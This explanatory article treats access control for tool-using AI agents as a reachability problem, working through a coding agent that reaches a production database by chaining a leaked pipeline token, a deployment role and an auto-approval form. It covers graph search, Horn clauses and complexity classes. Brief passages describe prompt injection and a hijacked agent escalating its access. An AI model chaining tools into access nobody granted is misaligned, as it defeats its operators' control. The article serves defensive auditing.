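# Checking whether an AI agent can chain its tools into a forbidden capability

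## The question and the background it needs

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The tools may read files, query a database, send mail or run code. Deciding which tools an agent gets is part of access control, the area of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. Reviewers commonly approve or reject each tool separately, based on what it does.

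Reviewing each tool separately does not cover what an agent can do by combining them. Suppose one tool lets an agent read customer records and another lets it send email to outside addresses. There can be good reasons to approve each, but an agent with both can email the records to a stranger, which no reviewer approved. Fifty tools form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. A dangerous combination can also arise while the agent is working, since a tool call may return a password, and the password may open a system that the review did not include.

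The question is whether one can determine, before an agent runs, if any sequence of steps open to it would give it a forbidden capability. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unsolved gaps, which are limits on what an agent can do by combining permitted actions and enforcement while the agent runs. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives a small example of the first gap. Two agents, each allowed one purchase, will buy two things, so a limit on each agent does not limit the task as a whole.

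### Agents, tool calls, credentials and delegation

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models. A language model plans and picks the next action, a memory stores earlier steps and knowledge, and tools connect the agent to an environment such as a file system or the web. Some tools only fetch information, while others change the environment. To update a file, for example, an agent calls one tool to read it, composes the new text, and calls another tool to save it.

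In a tool call, the program that runs the agent, called the host, gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The host carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks its next step. Surapani and colleagues count any such request as a tool invocation if it makes a system outside the model read, write, compute or transmit something, so low-risk reads count too. This is the right choice for questions about chains, because an agent often gets its next password from a read.

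A credential is data, such as a password, key or access token, that a service accepts as proof that whoever presents it may do something. The service usually checks little else. This matters more with agents because the model that picks the action, the user who wanted the task done, the host that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can be four separate parties. An intermediary can then use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, which security researchers have long called the confused deputy problem.

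Delegation means passing authority from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. Surapani and colleagues use "principal" for every party whose authority matters to a call, and arrange principals in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools. In a well-built system, each delegation can only preserve or narrow authority, a property called attenuation. Delegations need not form a simple chain. An agent can delegate to several others at once, and it can also receive authority from two sources, which is another way for permissions to combine.

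Much of this traffic now runs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools that dates from November 2024. A service that supports MCP runs a server, which publishes a list of tools with their names, descriptions and argument formats. Any host that supports MCP can read the list and call the tools, so developers don't need to write a new connector for each pair of agent and service. This setup also makes review harder, because a tool's behaviour can change while its published description stays the same.

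Wei and Xiong collect figures on the spread of MCP servers. There were roughly 50 public servers at launch and more than 10,000 by December 2025, and a census of one registry in August 2026 counted 22,408 entries. Of 7,973 remote servers that another group found live in 2026, about 41% exposed tools with no authentication. An agent needs only a network connection to use those tools, so a list of its credentials would not show that it has access to them.

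### The decision problem

A permission, in what follows, is anything the agent can hold that lets it do something: access to a tool, a credential, a role, a delegated right. The permission state is everything the agent holds at one moment, together with any counters and flags that decide what it may do next. The input to the problem has three parts:

- the starting state *s*₀, meaning the permissions that somebody has granted;
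- a finite list of rules, each giving a condition on the current state and the change that follows when the agent takes that step;
- the forbidden capability *F*, which is a permission, or a set of permissions held together, that the agent must never obtain.

The output is yes if there is a finite sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ in which a rule leads from each state to the next and the agent holds all of *F* in *s*ₖ. Otherwise it is no. A yes means the agent can chain its tools into the forbidden capability. Computer scientists call this kind of question a reachability problem.

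In the customer records example, *F* is the pair "read records" and "send outside mail". If the agent starts with both, the answer is yes with *k* = 0, before it has made a single call. Suppose instead that the operator withholds the mail tool but lets the agent edit a settings file, and the host loads any connector listed in that file, including the one for mail. This adds the rule that whoever can edit the settings can obtain "send outside mail", so the answer is still yes, with *k* = 1. If the operator also removes the right to edit the settings, and no other rule yields mail, the answer becomes no.

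The rules are part of the check's input, so a missing or incorrect rule can make its answer wrong. If the operator had not known that the host loads connectors from that file, they would have left out that rule, and the check would have wrongly reported that the agent could not reach the forbidden capability.

### Why the check assumes the worst

Wei and Xiong trace questions of this form to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers described an operating system's protection as a table of subjects, objects and rights and then studied what could be decided about it. Since then, access control has mostly relied on trusted code to fix the set of requests in advance. An agent, however, picks its own requests and revises its plan as it goes, so there is no program text an analyst could read to learn which calls it will make.

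Other people may also influence which tools an agent picks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email, and the agent reads and follows them. Kim and colleagues list real incidents, including one in which attackers reached private code repositories this way.

The check covers every sequence of tool calls that the rules allow, as if an adversary with unlimited patience were choosing them. The result therefore doesn't depend on the model's intentions or skill, with one exception. If the check finds that no allowed sequence reaches the forbidden capability, that result holds for a careless model, a hijacked one, or a stronger one installed later, as long as the permissions and rules stay the same. The exception is a model that discovers a software flaw, because it can then take a step that was missing from the rules and that the check didn't cover.

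A yes means only that some sequence of tool calls reaches *F*, so it is much weaker evidence than a no about what will happen. The answer is yes whether the sequence is two obvious calls or forty calls in an order that no model would ever try. An operator who wants to know how likely the outcome is has to observe the model's behavior instead. The worst-case assumption can also lead an operator to withdraw useful permissions to block sequences that would never have occurred. Losing those permissions is much easier to justify when *F* is write access to a bank's ledger than when it is write access to an office calendar.

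### A ladder of difficulty

If an agent can either hold or lack each of *n* permissions, there are 2ⁿ possible states. For 30 permissions that is about a billion, and a computer can go through them all. For 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A check at that size is feasible only if the rules have a form that lets an algorithm avoid going through the states one by one.

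Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory they need as the input grows. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it, so an easier method for that problem would give an easier method for all of them. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. The last column of the table describes the hardest problems at each level.

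| Class | What defines it | What it means for someone running a check |
|---|---|---|
| L | Memory for a fixed number of pointers into the input | Fast, and small enough to run anywhere |
| NL | The same memory, on a machine that may guess | Cheap; finding a path in a directed graph is complete for this class |
| P | Polynomial time | Practical to repeat at every change of permissions |
| NP | Every yes has a proof that a computer can verify in polynomial time | A dangerous sequence is easy to confirm once found, but the search for it may be long |
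| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | The shortest dangerous sequence may itself be too long to write out |
| EXPSPACE | Memory exponential in the input's size | Only small or specially structured cases are within reach |
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers correctly on every input | Faster computers do not help; the operator must restrict the rules or accept "don't know" |

In an NP problem, every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can verify a proposed list, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups. This is awkward for safety because an operator usually hopes to show that the answer is no, meaning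 that the agent cannot reach the forbidden capability, and nobody knows of short proofs for no answers in general.

Each class from L to EXPSPACE contains the ones above it in the table, and undecidable problems lie outside all six. A theorem from the 1960s shows that a machine with substantially more memory can always solve more problems, so PSPACE is strictly smaller than EXPSPACE. The same theorem, combined with Walter Savitch's 1970 result that a machine can do without guessing if it gets the square of the memory, shows that NL is strictly smaller than PSPACE. It is not known whether L differs from NL, NL from P, P from NP, or NP from PSPACE. At least one of the last three pairs must differ, since NL and PSPACE do, but no one has proved which.

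These questions have stayed open through a year in which AI systems settled many nearby ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that random bits don't let a machine with logarithmic memory solve any more problems, a result that *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists as L = RL = BPL. As far as anyone knows, random bits are weaker than the guessing allowed in NL, so whether L = NL is still open. Proving that they are equal would require showing that logarithmic memory is enough to find paths in directed graphs. The best general method uses the square of that amount, and Edenhofer (2026) writes in *A Space-space Trade-off for Directed st-Connectivity* that any improvement would be a major breakthrough. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof provides no technique strong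 enough to separate the traditional complexity classes.

The open questions determine how sure someone running a check can be that a version of the problem is hard. If it is EXPSPACE-complete, it provably has no polynomial-time method. If it is NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, that conclusion depends on a conjecture that most specialists think is probably true. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%.

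Aaronson's figure had dipped to 95% because of another result of October 2026, which changes what "NP-complete" suggests about running time. The standard example of an NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the *n* variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Researchers had long worked from the hypothesis that even a restricted form, 3-SAT, takes time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is of order *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows more slowly than *n*. The reduction in the exponent is very small at realistic sizes. For a million variables, the factor multiplying *n* is still about 0.97, taking logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant. Fortnow predicts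 in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the search technique used in today's satisfiability solvers.

Those solvers quickly handle many large formulas from real applications, so a problem can be NP-complete and still be solvable in practice. There is no guarantee that they will be quick on a new formula. Hardness results concern the worst possible permission configuration, and a particular operator's configuration may be far easier to check.

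The complexity of the check depends on what the rules can express. If every step needs just one permission and the agent never loses anything, the problem is path-finding in a directed graph, which is in NL. If a step can need two or more permissions at once, the complexity rises to P, which adds little computing time in practice. If credentials can expire and tokens can run out, the order of the calls matters, and the complexity can rise to PSPACE, or to EXPSPACE if tokens can accumulate without limit. If the agent can create new principals, such as sub-agents with their own accounts, the number of states has no fixed bound and the question can become undecidable.

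## The directed-graph model and why it is cheap to check

In the simplest permission system, every rule lets anyone who holds one permission, *u*, obtain another, *v*. An operator can draw these rules as a directed graph, called the permission graph, with a node for each permission and an arrow, or edge, from *u* to *v* for each rule. To find out whether the agent can obtain a forbidden permission, the operator looks for a path to it from one the agent already holds.

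### A coding agent and a production database

A company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs. The agent starts with permission to read tickets, in which users describe problems, and permission to read the repository, where the company keeps its source code. The company also has a pipeline, an automated system that tests new code and installs it on servers, but has not given the agent access to it. The forbidden capability *F* is writing to the production database, which holds live customer data.

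Some months ago a developer saved a pipeline token in one of the repository's configuration files. The pipeline accepts this token from anyone and runs any commands sent with it. The commands run under a deployment role, an account that can write to the production database and to a staging database used for tests. The pipeline's logs also contain the token. The example now has eight permissions and seven rules.

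| Whoever holds | can obtain | because |
|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Pipeline token | a configuration file contains it |
| Pipeline token | Run the pipeline | the pipeline accepts the token from anyone |
| Run the pipeline | Read the build logs | the pipeline returns its logs to whoever started it |
| Run the pipeline | Deployment role | submitted commands run under this role |
| Read the build logs | Pipeline token | the logs contain it |
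| Deployment role | Write to the staging database | the role has this right |
| Deployment role | Write to the production database | the role has this right |

No edge leaves "read tickets", and a prompt injection hidden in a ticket would not add one. A reviewer who looked only at the two permissions the operator granted would see a read-only agent.

### Searching the graph

Breadth-first search is the standard way to find everything reachable from a starting point. The program keeps a set of the permissions it has found and a frontier of those it found in the latest round. In each round, it follows every edge out of the frontier and collects the permissions it had not found before. It stops when it finds no new permissions in a round.

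| Round | New permissions | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read tickets, read the repository | 2 |
| 1 | Pipeline token | 3 |
| 2 | Run the pipeline | 4 |
| 3 | Read the build logs, deployment role | 6 |
| 4 | Write to the staging database, write to the production database | 8 |
| 5 | None | 8 |

The program reaches the production database in round 4, so the agent can chain its permissions into *F*. In the same round, the program follows the edge from the logs back to the token and skips the token because it has already found it. Loops in the graph therefore cannot make the search run forever.

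The search is correct because, after *k* rounds, the program has found exactly the permissions at most *k* steps from the start. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) uses this property in a proof. If the property holds after *k* rounds, it also holds after *k* + 1, since any permission *k* + 1 steps away has a predecessor *k* steps away, which is in the frontier. The shortest route to the production database is therefore four steps. If the program also records the predecessor that led it to each permission, it can print the route.

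Each permission enters the frontier at most once, so the program follows each edge at most once. With *n* permissions and *m* edges, the running time is O(*n* + *m*), so it grows at most in proportion to the size of the graph. For 10,000 permissions and 100,000 edges, that is roughly 110,000 elementary steps, which a laptop completes in a fraction of a second.

One search finds the whole closure, the set of everything the agent can obtain. The closure is also enough to check the case where *F* is several permissions held together. An agent that never loses anything can collect them one after another, so it can hold all of *F* exactly when every member of *F* is in the closure.

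### Why *n* nodes are enough for 2ⁿ states

The decision problem is about sequences of permission states, and eight permissions have 2⁸ = 256 possible states. The coding agent can reach 12 of them, including the one it starts in, and 4 of those include write access to the production database. The search could look at just the eight permissions, without listing any states, because of two assumptions: every rule needs only one permission, and the agent never loses a permission. Under these assumptions, the agent can obtain a forbidden permission *f* exactly when the permission graph has a path to *f* from a permission it starts with.

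Suppose first that such a path exists, *p*₀ → *p*₁ → … → *p*ₖ, where the agent starts with *p*₀ and *p*ₖ is *f*. The agent can apply the rules along the path in order, because each rule needs only the permission that the previous step supplied, and the agent still has it. After *k* steps it holds *f*.

Now suppose that some sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ ends with the agent holding *f*. Every permission in *s*₀ has a path of length zero from the start. If every permission in *s*ᵢ has a path from the start, then so does every permission in *s*ᵢ₊₁. This is because the only new permission *v* comes from a rule *u* → *v* with *u* in *s*ᵢ, and adding that edge to the path to *u* gives a path to *v*. So every permission in *s*ₖ, including *f*, has a path from the start.

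The proof also bounds the length of the shortest dangerous sequence. A shortest path never visits the same permission twice, so the agent needs at most *n* − 1 steps, however many states there are.

A rule that needs two permissions breaks the second half of the argument, because the new permission then depends on two paths instead of one. Losing permissions breaks a different part of the argument. If an agent can trade a single-use voucher for *a* or for *b*, the graph has a path to each, but the agent can never hold both.

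### When the graph exists only as a set of rules

With richer rules, there may be no small graph to search. The graph of permission states isn't written out in advance, so a program has to generate its nodes from the rules as it searches. Computer scientists call such a graph implicit or succinct.

A small set of rules can require a very long sequence of steps. In one example, the permissions are numbered from 1 to *n*, and rule *i* applies when the agent holds all of 1 to *i* − 1 but not *i*. The rule gives the agent *i* and takes away 1 to *i* − 1. With three permissions, an agent that starts with nothing passes through {1}, {2}, {1, 2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} before it holds {1, 2, 3}, which is the order of counting in binary. Exactly one rule applies at each step, so there is no shortcut. With 30 permissions, and therefore 30 rules, the agent needs 1,073,741,823 steps to hold them all,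 far too many for a reviewer to read.

In general, reachability in graphs described by such rules is PSPACE-complete. It is this hard because each permission can act as one bit of a computer's memory, which is 1 when the agent holds the permission and 0 when it does not. Each instruction of a program becomes a rule that changes a few bits. The agent can then reach *F* exactly when the program ends with a yes, so the check is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

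The counting rules are hard to check because they take permissions away and depend on several permissions at once, including the absence of one. The number of states alone does not explain the difficulty, since the coding agent also has 2ⁿ states.

### Finding paths by guessing

In complexity theory, the path question is called st-connectivity, or STCON. It is the problem of deciding whether a directed graph has a path from a node *s* to a node *t*. An agent that starts with several permissions fits this form if we add a node *s* with an edge to each of them. Conversely, any directed graph can represent a set of permissions, with one rule for each edge. The permission check is therefore exactly as hard as st-connectivity.

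The problem belongs to NL because a guessing machine with logarithmic memory can follow a path one node at a time. It stores the current node's number and a count of its steps. At each step it guesses a next node and checks whether the edge exists. It answers yes if it reaches *t*, and gives up if the edge is missing or it has taken *n* − 1 steps without reaching *t*. By definition, the machine solves the problem if some sequence of guesses leads to yes exactly when a path exists. With 10,000 permissions, a node number takes 14 bits, so the current node, the guess and the counter fit into 42 bits. Breadth-first search would use 10,000 bits just to record which permissions it had found.

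Real computers cannot guess in this way, but they can check a path that someone gives them. *Counting in logarithmic space* (2026) gives an equivalent definition of NL as the class of problems where every yes answer has a polynomial-length proof that an ordinary machine with logarithmic memory can check while reading it once from left to right. For st-connectivity, the proof is the path itself. The limit of one reading is essential, because a machine that could reread the proof could check yes answers to any problem in NP.

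St-connectivity is also complete for NL, because every problem in NL can be restated as a path question. Each such problem has a guessing machine *M* that solves it. A configuration of *M* is everything that determines what it can do next. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) lists this as its internal state, its position on the input, and its work memory with the position there. A memory of *c* · log₂ *n* bits has *n*ᶜ possible contents, so the number of configurations is polynomial in *n*. The graph has a node for each configuration and an edge wherever *M* can get from one to the next in a single step. *M* can answer yes exactly when a path leads from its starting configuration to an accepting one.

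Deciding whether a path exists is in NL, while "logspace" normally means L, which may be a smaller class. Path-finding is sometimes described as "checkable in logspace", which is accurate only if "checkable" means confirming a path already found.

The class UL lies between L and NL. A UL machine may guess, but at most one sequence of guesses may lead to a yes. In November 2026, Hoza proved in *NL = UL* that UL and NL are equal, so this restricted guessing is enough for the problem. *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026) describes settling whether NL = UL as a big intermediate step towards settling whether L = NL. A graph may have many paths from *s* to *t*, each of them a successful sequence of guesses, so Hoza weights the graph to make one path lighter than all the others, and the machine accepts only that path. Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *LogCFL = UAuxPDA(O(log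 n), poly(n))*, extend the technique to a larger class, using an idea that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, found. They construct a small family of weightings, at least three quarters of which leave no ties, so a machine can try them in turn until one works. These results don't give an operator a better program, because a UL machine still guesses.

### Doing without guesses

Savitch's method repeatedly splits the path in half, which lets it work without guesses in O(log² *n*) bits of memory. Suppose the program must check whether the coding agent can get from the repository to the production database in at most four steps. It tries each of the eight permissions as a midpoint. When it tries "run the pipeline", it checks whether the agent can get from the repository to running the pipeline in at most two steps, and from there to the database in at most two more. It splits each half again and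 finds the token in the middle of the first half and the deployment role in the middle of the second.

At each level of splitting, the program stores two endpoints and a midpoint, which takes O(log *n*) bits, and there are about log₂ *n* levels. For 10,000 permissions, that is 14 levels of 42 bits, or roughly 600 bits in all. The program is slow because it discards each answer and recomputes it whenever it is needed again. Its running time is *n*^O(log *n*), which for 10,000 permissions is around 10⁶⁰ steps in the worst case, so the operator would never get an answer. It saves some kilobytes of memory compared with breadth-first search.

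Savitch's method matters more for implicit graphs, where it shows that the check is in PSPACE. A graph of 2ⁿ states is far too big to store, but the logarithm of 2ⁿ is *n*, so the method needs only about *n*² bits, although it still takes impractically long to run.

There is little middle ground between the two methods. According to *Frontier Space-Time Algorithms Using Only Full Memory* (2026), the best known polynomial-time algorithm that saves memory needs about *n* / 2^Θ(√log *n*) bits. For 10,000 permissions, ignoring constants, that is only about a twelvefold reduction from *n* bits. Edenhofer notes that there is no known polynomial-time algorithm whose memory grows like *n* to a power below 1, and that some researchers think none exists.

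*SC Derandomization for Regular ROBPs and Models Beyond BPL* (2026) shows that O(log² *n*) memory and polynomial time are possible together for graphs in which only a limited number of walks connect any two nodes. The coding agent's graph doesn't qualify because its loop from the token through the pipeline and the logs back to the token allows infinitely many walks.

The largest improvement comes from removing the directions. Each edge in an undirected graph can be crossed both ways, and Omer Reingold proved in 2004 that an ordinary machine with logarithmic memory can then decide whether two nodes are connected, which puts the undirected problem in L. An older method gives some idea of why directions matter. In 1979 Romas Aleliunas and colleagues showed that a random walk, which picks a neighbouring node at random at every step, very probably visits everything it can reach in an undirected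 graph of *n* nodes within about *n*³ steps. On a chain of 40 undirected edges, the walk takes 1,600 steps on average to get from one end to the other. If the chain is directed and each node has a second edge back to the start, the walk has to choose the forward edge 40 times in a row, which takes more than a trillion steps on average.

The random walk needs random bits but very little memory, so Reingold's theorem also follows directly from the October 2026 proof that L = RL. *What the Machine Invented* describes a computer-checked version of that proof.

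Dropping the arrows to take advantage of this would cause false alarms. Suppose an agent may only write to the staging database. In the directed graph, it can't reach anything else from there. Without directions, the check would find a path from the staging database through the deployment role to the production database. Ignoring directions never hides a real path, so the undirected check would still be reliable when it found no path, but that would rarely happen in a connected system.

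### Proving that there is no path

A guessing machine with logarithmic memory can confirm that a path exists by following it. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently proved that such a machine can also confirm that no path exists. It doesn't have enough memory to list every permission the agent can reach, so in their method, inductive counting, it stores the number of them instead.

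A smaller version of the example has four permissions: repository, token, pipeline and database. Edges lead from the repository to the token and from the token to the pipeline, and the operator has removed every edge into the database. The agent starts with the repository. If *c*ₖ is the number of permissions it can hold after at most *k* steps, then *c*₀ = 1.

Suppose a checker has established that *c*₁ = 2 and must rule out that the agent can get the database within two steps. It receives a list of the permissions that the agent can obtain within one step, in a fixed order, each with a path. The list contains the repository, with an empty path, and the token, with the path from the repository. For each entry, the checker follows the path, confirms that the entry is not the database and has no edge to it, adds one to a counter and discards the entry. The final count is 2, which equals *c*₁,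 so the list is complete and the agent can't get the database within two steps. If the list had left out the token, the count would have been 1 and the checker would have rejected the list. The fixed order prevents a list from reaching the required count by repeating the repository.

The checker finds the next count the same way. For each of the four permissions, it receives either a path of at most *k* + 1 steps or a complete list that rules out such a path. The number of permissions with a path is *c*ₖ₊₁.

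| *k* | Obtainable in at most *k* steps | *c*ₖ | How the checker rules out the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repository | 1 | The agent does not start with it |
| 1 | Repository, token | 2 | A list of 1 permission, with no edge to the database |
| 2 | Repository, token, pipeline | 3 | A list of 2 permissions, with no edge to the database |
| 3 | Repository, token, pipeline | 3 | A list of 3 permissions, with no edge to the database |

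With four permissions, a shortest path has at most three steps, so the agent can never obtain the database. The checker stores a few counters and node numbers at any moment, which takes O(log *n*) bits. A guessing machine can guess the lists and paths for itself, so the problem of deciding that there is no path is also in NL.

So an operator can get a proof of a "safe" verdict on a permission graph, as well as of an "unsafe" one. However, the proof of safety by inductive counting can contain up to about *n*⁴ node numbers for *n* permissions, or 10¹⁶ for 10,000 permissions.

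A checker with ordinary memory can use a much shorter proof, the closure itself. Suppose the company removes the deployment role's right to write to the production database. Breadth-first search from the agent's two starting permissions now finds seven permissions. An auditor who receives this list must confirm that it includes both starting permissions, that it excludes the production database, and that none of the six remaining rules leads from a permission on the list to one outside it. Together, these checks show that the agent can never gain a permission outside the list. The auditor needs only one pass over the rules and does not have to trust the program that did the search. A checker with logarithmic memory couldn't use this proof because it can read the list only once, and the checks require repeated lookups.

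### What the small memory bound is worth

Operators seldom need to save memory on this check. If a program stores each edge as two four-byte numbers, 10 million edges take 80 megabytes, which fits on a phone. The linear running time matters more in practice, because it lets an operator repeat the search every time someone changes a permission.

Running the search backwards saves more work when a company has many agents, because it needs only one search for each forbidden permission. The program starts from the forbidden permission and follows the edges in reverse to find every permission that leads to it. Starting from write access to the production database, it finds the deployment role, then running the pipeline, then the token, and finally the repository and the build logs. Any agent that holds one of these five can get that access. Reading tickets and writing to the staging database are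 safe to grant.

Membership in NL also guarantees that many processors can share the work. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that a parallel method usually counts as efficient if it runs in time polynomial in log *n* on polynomially many processors. For st-connectivity, one can start with a table that marks every pair of permissions at most one step apart. Combining the table with itself marks the pairs at most two steps apart, and the next round marks those at most four steps apart. For 10,000 permissions, 14 rounds cover every possible path, while breadth-first search could need almost 10,000 rounds if the permissions formed one long chain. But each round of the table method takes up to 10¹² elementary operations if done in the obvious way, so breadth-first search is far faster on a single machine.

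An operator may find a language model useful for working out which edges exist, but an ordinary program should search for the path. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* models a language model as a fixed-depth circuit that may write out a short chain of reasoning. It proves that such a model cannot solve st-connectivity on all graphs, assuming that fixed-depth circuits cannot solve every problem in NL. A surrounding program that keeps a list of the permissions found and tests one edge at a time solves the problem in polynomial time.

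## Capabilities that need several permissions at once

Suppose the company with the coding agent tightens access to its production database. The deployment role used to be enough to write to the database, but now the writer must also hold an approved change ticket, which records that somebody has agreed to the change.

Waiting for approvals slows everyone down, so the company also sets up a web form that grants them automatically. Anyone can use the form, and it approves any request that quotes an open ticket and the log of a successful build. Anyone who can read both the tickets and the build logs can therefore get an approved change ticket.

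The example now has nine permissions and eight rules. Six rules are the same as before and need one permission each. The other two are conjunctive rules, which give a new permission only to someone who holds two others at once:

- "read tickets" and "read the build logs" together give "approved change ticket";
- "deployment role" and "approved change ticket" together give "write to the production database".

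The coding agent still starts with permission to read tickets and the repository.

### Why a graph is not enough

No directed graph on these nine permissions gives the right answer for every starting set. An agent that starts with the deployment role and an approved change ticket can write to production, so the graph must have a path to the production database from one of the two. A path from the role would wrongly imply that an agent with only the role can reach the production database, when it can get no further than the staging database. A path from the ticket would wrongly imply the same about an agent with only the ticket, which can obtain nothing else.

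Adding a node for "role and ticket" doesn't solve this, because the step into that node would also need two permissions. A graph with one node for every set of permissions would work, but it would have 2ⁿ nodes for n permissions.

An operator who only has graph-search software can still choose which kind of error to accept. Leaving out the conjunctive rules hides real routes, so the check would wrongly clear the coding agent. It is safer to replace each conjunctive rule with an edge from one of its inputs, because anyone who holds all the inputs holds that one. The graph then allows every real step and some false ones. The operator will get the fewest false alarms by choosing the input that the fewest agents can obtain.

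### Hypergraphs and closure

A directed hypergraph can express both kinds of rule exactly. Each of its hyperarcs leads from a set of nodes *S* to a single node *v*. Here a hyperarc (*S*, *v*) means that whoever holds everything in *S* can obtain *v*. An ordinary edge is a hyperarc with one node in *S*.

*Hydras* (2015) uses only hyperarcs with two inputs. Adding nodes converts rules with more inputs to this form. For example, a rule in which *a*, *b* and *c* give *v* becomes one rule in which *a* and *b* give a new node *x*, and another in which *x* and *c* give *v*.

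The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is the smallest set *C* that satisfies two conditions:

- *C* contains *A*;
- if *C* contains all of *S* for some hyperarc (*S*, *v*), it also contains *v*.

*Hydras* defines reachability by forward chaining. This procedure marks the starting nodes, then marks the output of any hyperarc whose inputs are all marked, and repeats this until no new nodes can be marked. The order of marking doesn't affect the result, because marking a node never stops a hyperarc from applying.

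The agent can obtain permissions in the same order, so it can hold the whole closure after at most *n* steps. It can never obtain a permission outside the closure, because the first such permission would have to come from a rule whose inputs are all in the closure, and the second condition rules that out. The check therefore still requires computing only one set of at most *n* permissions.

### Computing the closure with counters

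A simple program would reread every rule after each new permission. A faster one keeps a counter for each rule, showing how many inputs are still missing:

1. Set each rule's counter to its number of inputs, and list for each permission the rules that use it.
2. Put the starting permissions in a queue.
3. Take the next permission from the queue and subtract one from the counter of every rule on its list.
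4. When a counter reaches zero, add that rule's output to the queue, unless the program has already found it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty.

For the coding agent, the two conjunctive rules start with counters of 2.

| Permission taken from the queue | Missing for the change ticket | Missing for production | Newly found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | 1 | 2 | None |
| Read the repository | 1 | 2 | Pipeline token |
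| Pipeline token | 1 | 2 | Run the pipeline |
| Run the pipeline | 1 | 2 | Read the build logs, deployment role |
| Read the build logs | 0 | 2 | Approved change ticket |
| Deployment role | 0 | 1 | Write to the staging database |
| Approved change ticket | 0 | 0 | Write to the production database |
| Write to the staging database | 0 | 0 | None |
| Write to the production database | 0 | 0 | None |

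The agent can still write to the production database despite the new control. "Read tickets" didn't help it do so in the original example, but now the agent needs it to get the approval.

The algorithm removes each permission from the queue at most once and reduces a rule's counter at most once per input. With *n* permissions and *m* rules of at most *k* inputs each, the running time is therefore O(*n* + *mk*). For 10,000 permissions and 100,000 rules with three inputs each, that is about 310,000 basic steps, which take a fraction of a second on a laptop.

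The closure still works as a proof of safety, but the auditor now has to confirm that whenever all of a rule's inputs are on the list, its output is too.

### Horn clauses and Datalog

In logic, the rule "if *p* and *q*, then *r*" is equivalent to the clause "not *p*, or not *q*, or *r*". A clause with at most one variable that is not negated is called a Horn clause, after the logician Alfred Horn. The permission check becomes a formula made of Horn clauses, with one clause for each rule, one for each starting permission, and the clause "not *f*" for the forbidden permission *f*.

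Some choice of true and false satisfies this formula exactly when *f* is outside the closure. If *f* is outside, setting the permissions in the closure to true and all others to false satisfies every clause. If *f* is inside, the clauses force the permissions in the closure to be true one after another until they force *f*, which contradicts "not *f*". Satisfiability is NP-complete for formulas in general, but Horn clauses cannot express a choice such as "if *p*, then *q* or *r*", so a program has no alternatives to try.

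*The structure of polynomial growth for tree automata/transducers and MSO set queries* (2025) notes that the standard linear-time algorithms for Horn formulas find the satisfying assignment with the fewest true variables, which here is the closure. *On the complexity of strongly connected components in directed hypergraphs* (2011) describes the reverse translation, from any Horn formula to a hypergraph of proportional size in which one variable implies another exactly when the second is reachable from the first.

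Datalog is a language of if-then rules for querying databases. In Datalog, the new production rule is has(deployment role) ∧ has(approved change ticket) ⇒ has(write production). Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, proves that hypergraphs of this kind and Datalog programs without variables can be translated into each other without changing the closure. Spera acknowledges that the link between hyperarcs and Horn clauses is old, but the translation lets an operator use existing Datalog software, which can record the starting permissions that led to a result. For the production database, it would report "read tickets" and "read the repository", so the operator would know that withdrawing either permission would block the route.

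Operators also need to update the answer when the rules change. According to *The Horn Non-Clausal Class and its Polynomiality* (2021), adding a clause of length *q* to a satisfiable Horn formula takes O(*q*) time on average over a series of insertions. Deletion takes longer. Removing *m* clauses from an unsatisfiable formula can take O(*n* · *m*) time, because the program must check which conclusions still have another derivation.

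### Still fast, but probably outside NL

Conjunctive rules make the check P-complete. The standard proof starts from the monotone circuit value problem, the problem of deciding whether a circuit of AND and OR gates outputs true for given true or false inputs. This problem is P-complete because such circuits can represent any polynomial-time computation.

To turn a circuit into a permission system, create one permission for each input wire and each gate, and then:

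- let the agent start with the permissions for the true input wires;
- for an AND gate *g* with inputs *a* and *b*, add the rule that *a* and *b* together give *g*;
- for an OR gate *g* with inputs *a* and *b*, add a rule from *a* to *g* and another from *b* to *g*;
- forbid the permission for the output gate.

The agent can obtain a gate's permission exactly when the gate outputs true. This holds for the input wires by construction. If it holds for a gate's inputs, it holds for the gate too, because the rules match what AND and OR do. The forbidden permission is therefore in the closure exactly when the circuit outputs true. A program can write out these rules gate by gate in logarithmic memory, so an NL method for the permission check would give an NL method for every problem in P. Most specialists doubt that NL equals P.

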